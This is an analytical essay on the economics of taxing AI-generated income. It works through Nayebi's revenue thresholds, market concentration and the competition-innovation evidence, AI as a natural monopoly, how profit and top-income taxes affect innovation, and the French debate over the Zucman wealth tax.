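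Nayebi defines the transfer as a share of GDP. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking such a transfer to output, disposable income or total capital, because a payment fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy.

The table's capital shares are low partly because the calibration starts with capital earning only 15 percent of income, far below any measure for the United States. They are also long-run values, which assume that capital stays at 3.28 times output. At that ratio, the capital share would approach only about 54 percent even if machines did almost every task. If firms automated faster than investors could supply machines, capital would be scarcer and its share higher, as in the simulations by Aghion and colleagues.

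### How much capture the transfer would take

Because revenue is Θ(1−c) times the capital share, a government can also start from a plausible capital share and work out the capture rate that it needs. For a transfer of 11 percent of GDP, the rates are:

| Capital share | Costs take 60% | Costs take 20% | No operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 34% | 28% |
| 60% | 46% | 23% | 18% |
| 80% | 34% | 17% | 14% |
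| 100% | 28% | 14% | 11% |

The 20 percent figure is Nayebi's lower bound for c, based on OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote that fraction of its computing power to alignment research. If the capital share is 60 percent, as in the invented country after AI, the government would need to capture between a fifth and a half of capital income.

Nayebi concludes that most of the benefit comes from raising capture from low to moderate, and that going on to full nationalization adds less. He measures the benefit by how far the threshold falls. With his inputs, it falls from 5.6 to 3.2 when capture rises to one-third, then to 1.6 when capture is complete. Revenue, by contrast, is proportional to Θ, so at any given capital share each additional percentage point of capture brings in the same amount.

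Raising capture from one-third to 100 percent also lowers the required capital share from 83 to 28 percent, which is below the share that American owners of capital already receive. But full capture would leave private owners with no return, so only public ownership could achieve it. The paper's case for moderate capture is therefore stronger as an argument about investment than about the amount of revenue.

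The American capture rate may already be lower than the rate assumed in the model. The 13 to 16 percent range describes large profitable corporations from 2008 to 2012. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Income Tax* (2022), their average effective rate was 16 percent in 2014 and 9 percent in 2018, after a 2017 law cut the top statutory rate from 35 to 21 percent. At 9 percent, the American ceiling is 3.6 percent of GDP, the same as in the United Arab Emirates row above.

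More recent totals are consistent with a low rate. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects corporate income tax revenue of 1.3 percent of GDP in 2026 and domestic corporate profits of 11.1 percent, so the tax takes about 12 percent of profits. Shareholders also pay tax on dividends and capital gains, which would raise the total rate.

Corporate tax receipts have also been falling. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) shows a decline in the first half of fiscal 2026, and The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reports a drop of $86 billion, or 24 percent, over the first nine months. Heavy investment could lower the capture rate further while AI capital is growing, because companies deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits. Earlier deductions mostly postpone the tax, but the postponed amount keeps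 growing as long as companies spend more on data centers each year.

### Normal returns and money already spent

Nayebi uses "AI rents" for all capital income from AI, which is much broader than pure rent. Proposition 1 assumes perfect competition, so this income consists entirely of payments for the use of machines. Most of it covers depreciation and the normal return. In a separate version, the paper adds monopoly profit, which lowers the threshold.

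At the start of the calibration, when z is 1, capital income is 15 percent of GDP but replacing worn-out capital costs 18 percent. The average investor therefore loses money before paying any tax, leaving nothing to fund a transfer. No one would keep investing at a loss, but the model has people save 22 percent of output anyway because its saving rate is fixed regardless of returns.

That assumption also leaves out the investment lost when the government takes a larger share of the return. Suppose investors need 4 percent a year after tax. A machine must earn 4.7 percent after depreciation if the government takes 14.5 percent of the return, and 6.0 percent if it takes a third. At the higher rate, machines that earn between 4.7 and 6.0 percent would no longer be worth buying, and the economy would have less capital. Nayebi acknowledges that a levy could deter investment or drive it abroad,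 and he does not claim to have found the best tax rate. The ceiling is therefore the most a government could raise if investment stayed the same, and the actual maximum is lower if the tax falls on normal returns.

His definition also makes the tax base wider than AI. The capital stock in the calibration comes from figures for the whole economy, which include houses, warehouses and ordinary machinery. If capital received 60 percent of GDP and AI accounted for half of that, the government would raise 1.7 percent of GDP from AI at today's capture rate with Nayebi's cost share.

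Not all of this revenue is available for a new program, because the condition b ≤ Θ(1−c) × capital share counts every dollar the government collects from capital, including dollars that already pay for something else. In fiscal 2026 the federal government took in $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). If the existing corporate tax of 1.3 percent of GDP counts toward the 5.8 percent ceiling, at most 4.5 percent of GDP would be new money. Closing the deficit that CBO projected for 2026, also 5.8 percent of GDP, would use the whole 5.8 percent and leave nothing for a transfer.

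Reaching the ceiling would also eliminate revenue from taxes on wages, because owners of capital can receive all income only if workers receive none. Federal payroll taxes alone raise about 5.7 percent of GDP, so the government would lose almost as much from them as it could collect at the ceiling, even before counting the lost income tax on wages.

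## How market concentration changes the money available

Nayebi's main capability threshold assumes that AI suppliers compete. A company with few rivals can charge more than competition would allow, and a government could tax the extra profit. But concentration also changes how fast firms innovate and adopt AI, and any harm from those changes may outweigh the benefit of the extra profit.

### Profit as a reward and as a barrier

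Aghion sees regulating a market economy largely as managing the tension between rewarding innovators with rents and letting them use those rents to keep newcomers out. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) describes how large technology companies can block a newcomer by making their platforms work badly with its product or by buying it. The European Commission's 2004 case against Microsoft centered on the first method.

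In the earlier worked example of the 1992 model, profit was 21 percent of final output, and most of it paid for research. If the current monopolist could block everyone else from doing research, the researchers would move to production, output would jump by 25 percent, and the whole 21 percent would become pure rent. The government could tax that rent without reducing innovation, because innovation would already have stopped. But growth would stop too, and after about nine years output would be lower than if research had continued. A treasury that looked only a few years ahead would still prefer the blocked economy.

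### The inverted U

More competition always reduces research in the 1992 model because it lowers the profit of whoever succeeds. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) changed this in *Competition and Innovation* by letting established firms innovate one step at a time. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. If the leader innovates again, the laggard copies the leader's previous technology, so the gap never exceeds one step.

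If an innovation cuts costs by a factor of 1.2, the leader can charge its rival's cost and keep a sixth of its sales as profit, while the rival earns nothing. When two firms have equal costs, their profits depend on how much they collude. With full collusion, each earns half of a leader's profit. With none, they undercut each other until both earn zero. The model measures competition by how little firms with equal costs collude.

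If a technological leader earns a profit of 100 a year, two firms with equal technology that collude fully earn 50 each, so either would gain only 50 by getting ahead. If competition has cut their profits to zero, getting ahead gains a firm the full 100, so both do more research. This is the escape-competition effect. Competition has the opposite effect on laggards, because catching up with the leader is worth 50 a year under full collusion and nothing under full competition. Aghion calls this the discouragement effect, and the 2005 article calls it the Schumpeterian effect. Some laggards still do research under full competition, since a firm has to catch up before it can take the lead.

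The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how much time industries spend in each state. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so industries stay level for long periods and more competition increases innovation. When competition is strong, one of the level firms soon pulls ahead, and industries spend most of their time with a discouraged laggard, so more competition slows innovation. Innovation can therefore rise and then fall as competition increases, forming an inverted U.

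The table solves the model for a step of 1.2 and a laggard that would catch up by copying once in five years, on average, if it did no research:

| Profit of a level firm, % of a leader's | Time with one firm ahead | Innovation (peak = 100) | Profit, % of sales | Profit after research, % of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (full collusion) | 56% | 96 | 16.7 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 67% | 100 | 13.3 | 8.4 |
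| 0 (full competition) | 72% | 99 | 11.9 | 6.6 |

In this example, competition affects the tax base much more than it affects innovation. Profit after research falls by almost half from the first row to the last, while innovation changes by only 4 percent. Some profit remains after research even in the last row because no third firm can enter, unlike in the 1992 model, where free entry eliminates that profit.

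### How the evidence has held up

The original evidence came from 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. Aghion and colleagues counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by profit margins after subtracting an estimated cost of capital. The fitted curve peaks at a margin of about 5 percent of sales. Its coefficients imply 36 percent fewer patents than at the peak when the margin is 10 percent, and 44 percent fewer when it is zero. This curve is much steeper than the one in the worked example.

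Innovation also affects margins, so a simple correlation could mislead. The researchers therefore used changes in competition caused by government policy: the privatizations of the Thatcher years, the European single market, and interventions by the British competition authority. They still found an inverted U. When they replaced patents with research spending, the shape was the same but the estimates were not statistically significant, partly because few British firms had to report research spending before 1990.

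Later tests disagree about the shape of the relationship between competition and innovation. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, reused the British data and found that more competition went with more innovation until a break in the early 1980s, after which there was no relationship. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship in American data, but Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found faster technological progress in more competitive American industries. Hashmi suggests that British firms may have been closer to one another technologically than American firms were, which would make the escape-competition effect stronger in Britain.

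Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalyzed the British data and again found a curve that rises and then falls, with a probability above 99 percent. But his model, like the original, forces every industry's curve to have the same shape, and he writes that the result depends on this assumption.

The separate effects are better supported than the curve. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues report two laboratory experiments in which participants paid for research that moved them up one step at a time. More competition raised research by participants who were level with their rivals and lowered it for those who had fallen behind, especially when the game was short.

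Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well", though on average the relationship between competition and innovation is more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 article, so this is not a neutral verdict. The average relationship is more useful for policy than the inverted U, because it suggests that a government would usually lose some innovation by tolerating concentration in order to have larger profits to tax.

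### Nayebi's larger pool

Nayebi measures concentration by θ, the sum of the squared market shares of the AI suppliers. It is 1 for a monopoly, 0.5 for two equal firms and 0.1 for ten. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. In a standard model of firms that choose how much to sell, the markup is a fraction θ/ε of the price. If ε is 2, a monopolist charging $100 has a unit cost of $50. Proposition 2 in Nayebi's paper treats θ/ε as pure profit and adds it to the capital share:

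b ≤ Θ(1−c) × (capital share + θ/ε)

With the American inputs and ε = 1 (the value in the paper's chart), the threshold falls from 5.6 under competition to 4.5 with two suppliers and 3.4 with one. Nayebi calls this a fiscal result and does not claim that it makes monopoly desirable.

The proposition overstates the gain because it applies θ/ε to all of GDP, as if the AI suppliers sold everything the economy produces. Under this formula, a monopoly with ε = 1 earns pure profit equal to 100 percent of GDP. At the threshold of 3.4, capital would have to receive another 90 percent, for the same impossible total of 190 percent as under competition. A monopolist facing ε = 1 would also never settle on a price, because each 1 percent increase would reduce the quantity it sells by 1 percent, leaving revenue unchanged and lowering its costs.

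A calculation limited to AI gives much smaller numbers. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes a model by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter in which the AI sector grows from about 3 percent of GDP to 8 percent by 2030 in the moderate scenario. If all of the sector's output were pure profit, a 14.5 percent tax would raise 0.4 percent of GDP now and 1.2 percent in 2030.

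The proposition is too pessimistic in deducting operating costs of 60 percent from pure profit, which is already net of costs. Without that deduction, a transfer of 11 percent of GDP would require pure profits of 76 percent of GDP at today's capture rate, or 33 percent if the government took a third of them. CBO projects total domestic corporate profits of 11.1 percent of GDP.

### What buyers lose

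Under competition, the gains from cheaper AI go to buyers as lower prices, which leaves less profit to tax. To compare the two cases, suppose buyers want 100 − P units of an AI service when the price is P dollars, and each unit costs $20 to supply. The buyers' gain in the table is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Suppliers | Price | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
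|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 | $2,400 |
| 2 | $47 | 53 | $1,422 | $1,422 | $2,844 |
| 10 | $27 | 73 | $529 | $2,645 | $3,174 |
| Very many | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 | $3,200 |

Monopoly creates $1,600 of profit but costs buyers $2,400, so even a 100 percent profit tax would not raise enough to compensate them fully. A 14.5 percent tax raises $232.

The totals don't show who benefits. Lower prices help people in proportion to how much they buy of what AI produces, directly or through other products, while an equal cash payment reaches everyone. A household that buys almost nothing made with AI could therefore be better off with a monopoly that is heavily taxed to fund such payments. But the productivity forecasts for the whole economy depend on competition. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) notes that they assume broad access to powerful, affordable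 AI tools.

### When one company makes all the AI

Jackson and Kanik add a monopolist to their model of workers who build AI and workers who compete with it. The monopolist produces less AI than competing firms would, because each extra unit lowers the price of AI and hiring more engineers raises their pay. The wage of workers who compete with AI equals the price of AI, so that wage falls more slowly than it would under competition between firms.

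The next table solves their equations for the same two equal groups as before, each with a wage of 100 before AI adoption:

| AI productivity (A) | Substitutable workers' loss, competition | Substitutable workers' loss, monopoly | Monopoly profit | Profit tax needed to cover the loss | Output below competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 16 | 6 | 270% | 1% |
| 4 | 50 | 31 | 24 | 130% | 5% |
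| 9 | 67 | 46 | 59 | 79% | 10% |
| 16 | 75 | 56 | 94 | 60% | 14% |

Early profits are too small to cover workers' lost pay because the monopolist earns a thin margin on few units, while pay falls for every substitutable worker. In the simulation by Jackson and Kanik, profit exceeds the loss once A passes about 5.9. But just past that point, the government would have to take nearly all of the profit to cover the loss. A one-third profit tax would not cover it until A reached about 65.

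Under monopoly, as under competition, a tax on the engineers who build AI would be enough to keep substitutable workers at 100 at every stage, but the engineers would keep less under monopoly. At A = 4, they keep 150 under competition. Under monopoly, they keep 114 if the government does not tax profit and 125 if it takes half. In this model, concentration makes a profit tax possible but shrinks the total that a government could share out.

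The slower fall in wages has some value because it gives workers more time to adjust. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) conclude that an AI company concerned with overall welfare should set prices closer to cost than a profit-maximizing company would, while one concerned mainly with stable employment should charge more than the profit-maximizing price in the short run.

Jackson and Kanik take AI productivity as given, so their monopolist cannot speed up or slow down research. They leave open whether monopoly has advantages for developing AI. Evidence on competition and innovation makes a large advantage unlikely, but little of it comes from industries with development costs as high as AI's.

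### Who earned money from AI in 2026

Model developers had large revenues, but OpenAI was losing money. It had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A profit tax collects nothing from a company that is losing money, and it may collect little for some years after the losses end, because companies can usually deduct past losses from later profits.

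Much of what developers spend goes to cloud companies, which buy chips and build data centers. According to Windfall Trust, the five largest cloud companies invested roughly $380 billion in 2025, and the Wachters estimate $755 billion for 2026. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) describes Nvidia as dominant in advanced chips, so large pure rents are more likely in chips than in the models that run on them.

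The size of the investment is a poor guide to how much profit there will be to tax. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and investors require 3 percent on top, as in Albrecht's example, $755 billion of equipment has to earn about $250 billion a year. Of that, $227 billion replaces lost value and $23 billion is a return. Anything the cloud companies earn beyond the $250 billion would be pure rent, and the amount of rent depends on how many of them compete for the same customers.

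Companies that use AI could also profit from it. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a paper on the OECD's AI site, finds no significant increase in market power at firms that adopted older, non-generative AI. Among developers, concentration in AI innovation tends to accompany concentration in sales. These are correlations, and large, successful firms may simply patent more.

Free models hold down what developers can charge. Korinek and Vipra study the market for large AI models in *Concentrating intelligence* (2025). Their 2024 working paper describes how Meta, a latecomer, gave its models away because that was the only way to matter in the market. By November 2026, American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, partly because the models were cheap, according to a congressional report covered in The Record's *US companies' use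 of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). When a model is free, its users and the owners of the hardware that runs it receive the value. This fits the prediction by Growiec and colleagues that income will go to hardware.

### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

Competition among developers may not last, because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. Suppose the market is 10 billion units of AI service, training a model costs $10 billion, and running it costs $1 a unit. A single developer can supply the market at an average cost of $2 a unit. Four developers with equal shares would each have to charge $5 a unit to break even, but if their models are nearly identical, price competition pushes the price toward $1 and none recovers its training cost. Some will leave or merge. Economists call a market that one firm can supply most cheaply a natural monopoly, and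 Korinek and Vipra see this as a possible outcome for AI models.

By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories whose models had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its rivals a year earlier. Users preferred the highest-ranked model to the second-ranked one only 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 20 months, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. The four leading laboratories had each released or updated their best model within about three months, as technologically level firms do in the 2005 model when competition is intense.

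How much a natural monopoly would provide to tax depends on how easily a rival could enter. If another company could raise $10 billion and take the market, the sole supplier would have to keep its price near $2. Half the price would be markup and would count as pure profit in Nayebi's formula, but all of that markup would go to repaying the cost of training. If the supplier could charge $5 without losing sales, it would earn $30 billion in pure rent. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so entry was still possible in 2024 for someone with enough money.

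Natural monopoly also complicates the price cap that Jackson and Kanik propose as one way to restore the competitive outcome. Their monopolist has no fixed costs, so the government can cap the price at the cost of the last unit. In the example here, that cap would be $1, and the company would lose $10 billion. A workable cap would have to be at least $2, and a regulator would need to know the training cost to set it.

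### Countries that import AI

Most countries cannot tax the profits of AI developers directly because the companies are based elsewhere. Athey and Scott Morton model such a country, where a foreign monopolist supplies AI and the fees for using it leave the economy.

A country can lose income when its firms replace workers with foreign AI. Suppose a firm pays workers $100 to do a job, and a foreign supplier offers AI that does the same job for $95. The firm saves $5, and the displaced workers find other jobs at $60, because many people are now looking for the same work. National income from this activity falls from $100 to $65. At a fee of $20, the firm would save $80 and national income would rise to $140. The country gains only if the fee is below the $60 that displaced workers can earn elsewhere, but the firm adopts AI at any fee below $100 because it ignores both the lost wages and the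 money going abroad.

Athey and Scott Morton show that a higher AI price, which in many models protects the workers whom AI would displace, can hurt them when AI is cheap enough to replace both skilled and unskilled workers. The few workers still needed in the sector that uses AI may then be mainly unskilled again. If the supplier raises its price, that sector shrinks and unskilled wages fall further. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because displaced workers lose when AI arrives and again when its price rises.

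The monopolist can charge both a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. Usage fees raise the cost of every unit that firms produce, while access fees keep some firms out of the market, which leaves customers with fewer products. If a government caps one fee, the supplier raises the other. Athey and Scott Morton therefore suggest regulating both and helping displaced workers find productive jobs. The $60 in the example matters as much as the $95 fee. If training or more public jobs in health care and education raised the $60 to $90, national income would fall only to $95 at the high fee.

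An importing country can also tax the payments as they leave, which Nayebi lists among the main options for countries without their own AI developers. In the example, the supplier already charges almost as much as the firm will pay, so it cannot pass on much of a tax. If running the AI costs $20, a tax of $35 on each $95 fee would still leave the supplier a $40 profit and would return national income to $100. The supplier could avoid a tax on usage fees alone by charging for access instead, so the tax would have to cover both. The supplier could also threaten to leave the country, which would be more credible if the market were small.

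## What taxing innovation profits does to innovation

The revenue ceilings for capital income are based on the assumption that firms would invest as much after a tax as before it. That assumption is weakest for innovation profit, because firms do research to earn it. Adding one term to the Aghion–Howitt model is enough to show how much a profit tax reduces growth.

### A tax that ignores research costs

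Suppose the government takes a fraction τ of the monopolist's profit and lets nobody deduct the cost of research. Whoever invents the next product keeps only 1−τ of what it earns, so the arbitrage equation becomes

r + λn = λγ(1−τ) × (1−α)/α × (L − n)

With the numbers of the earlier worked example, it gives:

| Tax on profit | People in research | Average life of a rent | Growth per year | Revenue, % of final output |
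|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 7.3 years | 2.5% | 0 |
| 30% | 19% | 10.5 years | 1.7% | 6.3 |
| 50% | 13% | 16 years | 1.1% | 10.5 |
| 70% | 5% | 43 years | 0.4% | 14.7 |
| 81% | 0% | no end | 0% | 17 |

At a tax rate of 81 percent, nobody does research, because a production job pays better than a chance at the 19 percent of profit an inventor would keep.

Profit is 21 percent of final output at every tax rate, so revenue as a share of output rises in proportion to the rate. The tax does harm only by slowing growth, and the revenue lost to slower growth takes a long time to outweigh the gain from a higher rate. The 50 percent tax initially raises 76 percent more than the 30 percent tax, and it continues to raise more for about 94 years. After that, the 30 percent tax raises more because the economy has grown so much larger under it.

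Workers lose much sooner. Suppose the government gives them all the revenue from the 30 percent tax. Wages drop by 3 percent at first as former researchers look for production jobs, but with the transfer, workers' total income is 7 percent higher than it would have been without the tax. After about nine years it is lower than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. In this model, a profit tax without deductions can fund a short program but is a poor way to fund a permanent one.

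### Letting firms deduct research

Now suppose firms can deduct research spending at the same rate, and the government pays a refund to any firm without enough profit to deduct from. At a 50 percent rate, $100 of research costs the firm $50, and the firm keeps half of whatever the research earns. The factor 1−τ appears on both sides of the arbitrage equation and cancels. Research stays at 27 percent of the workforce and growth at 2.5 percent.

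However, the tax base shrinks from 21 percent of final output to 2.5 percent once research wages are subtracted. A 50 percent tax takes 10.5 percent of final output from the monopolist and pays 9.2 percent back to people whose research has not succeeded. The remaining 1.3 percent is about 1 percent of GDP, while a $12,000 payment to every American adult would cost 11 percent of GDP.

Even this small sum comes entirely from the patent that already existed when the tax began. The government takes half of that patent's profit without having paid for any of the research, so the present value of all its future net revenue is exactly half the patent's value. New patents add nothing to this because, with free entry, the expected profit from each one only just covers the research and a normal return. The government pays half the cost and takes half the profit, so it also earns only a normal return.

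Public finance economists call this a cash-flow tax. According to Korinek and Lockwood, it can isolate rents in theory if firms deduct all their investment at once and cannot deduct interest, but it has to treat losses in the same way as gains, which is difficult in practice. The earlier project, which cost 100 and had an 11 in 13 chance of earning 130, shows why refunds for losses matter. With refunds, a 50 percent tax halves both the cost and the expected earnings of 110, so the project is still just worth doing. If only successful firms can deduct their research, the expected earnings after tax are 97, which is less than the cost. Any tax above zero would then stop the project, because it only just breaks even without tax.

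Corporate taxes may reduce innovation even where firms deduct their research. Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2021), in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, give as one reason that founders who work for years at low pay invest effort that no one can deduct. Another reason is that firms short of credit pay for new research out of past profits.

### Where pure rents are larger

A tax that lets firms deduct research costs raises more revenue when profits reflect something besides those costs. Ordinary luck adds no revenue on average, as the risky project showed, but a gain that no investor had counted on can. If investors put 100 into a company expecting to get back 110, and an unforeseen boom makes the stake worth 1,000, a tax on the extra 890 would not have changed their decision to invest. It would change later investors' decisions if they expected the government to do the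 same to them.

Barriers to entry create lasting rents. In the worked example, suppose that research requires a special chip and that there are only enough chips for 15 percent of people to do research. Each researcher can then expect to earn 1.75 times the production wage. Because anyone would do research for the production wage, the chip owners can charge the difference, which gives them a rent of 6.5 percent of final output. The economy has half as many researchers as it would with free entry, so it grows only 1.4 percent a year. A government could tax away most of the rent without reducing research, as long as the supply of chips is fixed. If manufacturers could make more chips, the tax would discourage them from making more.

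Scarce data works the same way if nobody can collect it again. Korinek and Lockwood point out that separating such rents from ordinary returns becomes more valuable as the labor share falls, because capital income then makes up more of the tax base. They find that if a government can't tell the two apart and has to tax them at one rate, the presence of fixed factors raises the best rate, at least where consumption taxes cannot go any higher.

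### When ideas benefit everyone

Charles Jones (2022), in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas*, extends the argument from company profits to the personal incomes of founders and other top earners. A government can subsidize a laboratory, but it has no obvious way to subsidize Walmart's business methods or the creation of Uber. Walmart reported no research spending in its 2018 filings, and in 2012 only 15 percent of American workers were at firms that did any official research. People who develop such ideas are rewarded with high incomes, which the top tax rate reduces.

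An idea also differs from a machine in that everyone can use it at once. If a tax leads a surgeon to work less, the main loss is the surgeon's own income, but if it leads an inventor to work less, people who never pay the top rate become poorer too.

Jones considers raising the top tax rate from 50 to 75 percent. The rate applies to about 10 percent of American income, so the increase raises 2.5 percent of GDP if nobody changes their behavior. In his baseline, it also lowers GDP per person by about 7 percent in the long run. This figure follows, for example, if halving the share of income inventors keep reduces ideas by 13 percent and output rises with the square root of ideas. If the government gives all the revenue to the poorer half of the population, Jones finds that they gain 5 percent from the transfer and lose 7 percent from slower innovation.

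The 5 percent gain is correct only if the poorer half receives half of all income. If it received a fifth, the same 2.5 percent of GDP would raise its income by 12.5 percent, and it would gain from the tax. The poorer half loses only if it starts with more than about 36 percent of national income, and its share in the United States is smaller than that. His example is therefore better evidence about the average worker than about the people a large transfer would mainly help.

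The best top tax rate in Jones's model depends heavily on the goal. The revenue-maximizing rate is 91 percent when the calculation leaves out the tax's effect on ideas and 65 percent when it includes that effect. The best rate for workers, who care about their wages as well as the transfer, is 9 percent. Other plausible parameters give anything from a 26 percent subsidy to a 50 percent tax. Jones says his aim is to show that calculations should include the effect on ideas, not to find the right top rate.

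### The case for high top rates

The standard calculation, by the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, assumes that when a top earner works less, only their own income falls. The top tax rate that raises the most revenue is then 1/(1 + a × e), where e is the percentage by which top incomes rise when earners keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar, and a is lower when top incomes are more unequal. If a is 1.5 and e is 0.2, the rate is about 77 percent, as Jones (2020) shows in slides on his paper. If e is 0.5, it is 57 percent.

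Other work that Jones reviews supports high rates for different reasons. Thomas Piketty, Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva argue that some top earners bargain for pay at others' expense, and that high rates reduce the incentive to do so. Fabian Kindermann and Dirk Krueger find that top rates as high as 90 percent may be best in a model where people face large income risks. Tax revenue can also fund innovation. At a symposium in Brussels in March 2026, the economist Joseph Stiglitz argued that innovation depends on public funding for research and education, citing the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he said were over 90 percent publicly funded (discussion summarized by Popa and Valério (2026) in *Tax Policy through Economic Lenses*).

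How much a top tax rate discourages inventors depends partly on how they value a small chance of an enormous prize. One study found that nearly 75 percent of entrepreneurs with venture capital funding received nothing when they sold or closed their companies, while a few received more than a billion dollars. Jones takes this to mean that the tax on success could matter a great deal. Alex Bell and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the similarly uneven earnings of inventors, because the top rate applies only when someone is already so rich that the extra money hardly matters to them.

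A calculation with the risk aversion that Jones mentions supports Bell and colleagues for the largest prizes. For a founder with $1 million of other resources, halving a $1 billion prize reduces the satisfaction it would bring by 0.1 percent, and halving a $10 million prize reduces it by 8 percent. But the founder's investors usually spread their money over many companies and care about the average return, so halving either prize halves its value to them. High taxes on the personal fortunes of the most successful founders should therefore harm innovation less than equally high taxes on their companies' profits.

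### How inventors have responded to taxes

Akcigit and colleagues directly measured how innovation responds to taxes. They followed everyone who had patented in the United States since 1920, and combined existing records of state income taxes with a history of state corporate tax rates that they assembled. States might cut taxes because their economies are doing badly, which would distort a simple comparison, so they compared inventors in different tax brackets in the same state and year. They also used changes in each state's total tax burden that came from federal tax changes, and studied what happened after sharp tax increases and cuts.

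Their results are elasticities with respect to the keep rate, the share of each extra dollar that remains after tax:

| Effect of a 1% higher keep rate | Personal income tax | Corporate income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Patents in a state | +0.8 to 1.8% | +1.3 to 2.8% |
| Patents by an individual inventor | +0.8% | +0.49% (inventors who work for companies) |
| Number of inventors living in a state | +0.34% | +1% |

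Higher taxes reduced the number of inventions but left their average quality, which Akcigit and colleagues measured by later citations, unchanged.

The state estimates for corporate tax are large mainly because inventors moved to other states, which shifts patents between states. The estimate for individual inventors is therefore the better guide to a national tax. If the corporate rate rose from 21 to 30 percent, the share of profit a company keeps would fall from 79 to 70 percent. The individual estimate implies that company inventors would produce about 6 percent fewer patents, while the state estimates imply 15 to 29 percent fewer.

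The 30 percent tax in the Aghion–Howitt example reduces research by 30 percent, an elasticity of about 1. The individual-level estimate for corporate taxes is about half that, 0.49. With that elasticity, the 30 percent tax would lower growth from 2.5 to 2.1 percent, and the 50 percent tax would lower it to 1.8 percent. Research could respond more strongly to a tax without deductions, because the estimate comes from corporate taxes, which let firms deduct researchers' wages from taxable profits.

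The model also treats everyone as equally good at research. Nir Jaimovich and Sergio Rebelo, whose work Jones describes, let talent vary. At low tax rates, the researchers who quit are the least talented, so growth hardly changes, but at high rates the best ones begin to do less and growth falls steeply. A planner in their model would tax profits at 30 to 35 percent. The differences in talent would explain why economists have found so little evidence that ordinary tax changes affect long-run growth, but that evidence does not show that rates far above those countries have tried would do little harm to growth.

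Averages hide a similar difference in the patent data. Jones picks out results showing that most inventors respond little to the top tax rate, with an elasticity of 0.18 or less, while the most prolific tenth have an elasticity of 0.8 or 0.9. He uses 0.1 to 0.3 for inventors as a whole. In an earlier study, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva found that a 1 percent higher keep rate raised the number of foreign star inventors in a country by about 1 percent, but the number of domestic ones by only 0.03 percent. A high tax may therefore keep out more star inventors than it drives away.

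Aghion, Akcigit, Antonin Bergeaud, Richard Blundell and David Hémous found that American states with more innovation have a larger share of income going to the top 1 percent, but not more inequality by broader measures. Their work, which Aghion cited in his Nobel lecture, also links innovation by new firms to greater social mobility. That is a reason to tax the returns on successful new firms differently from the returns on inherited wealth, and it helps explain Aghion's part in a French tax dispute.

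### Aghion against the Zucman tax

The economist Gabriel Zucman proposes that anyone with €100 million or more pay at least 2 percent of their wealth in tax each year. People who already pay that much in other taxes would owe nothing more. The plan, which Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026) calls the Zucman tax, would cover about 1,800 French households.

Aghion objects that Zucman's proposed wealth tax would hit founders whose wealth exists only on paper. His main example is Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models that was not yet making a profit. Its founders own valuable shares and might have to sell some every year to pay the tax. "Zucman would kill Mistral," he said in an interview with the Financial Times (Johnston (2025), in *Macron's legacy will be better than people think*). He argued that exempting start-ups would not help, because investors would expect the tax to apply once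 the company no longer counted as one. Two months earlier, at a debate with Zucman in September 2025, he had been more open to exemptions, suggesting a rate of 0.5 percent with relief for younger firms, or a tax on idle wealth in family holding companies.

Zucman replied in the same debate that cases like Mistral are "a few dozen exceptions" for which the government could find solutions, according to French Tech Journal's *Wealth Tax Smackdown*. He proposes letting such founders pay the tax in shares, which the state could then sell to the company's employees or to other French investors, but not abroad. Il Foglio's *Mistral AI is growing in France, but there is debate* (2026) calls this expropriation.

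A founder with a €1 billion stake and no other income would give up 2 percent of it a year to pay the tax and would have 82 percent of the shares left after ten years. In the Aghion–Howitt example, a 2 percent annual tax on the value of every patent adds two percentage points to the rate at which investors discount future profit. Growth drops from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, the same as under a 10 percent profit tax without deductions. By this measure the tax is a moderate burden. But the model assumes that owners can sell shares easily and cannot leave the country, while Aghion's objection is mainly about forced sales and companies that relocate.

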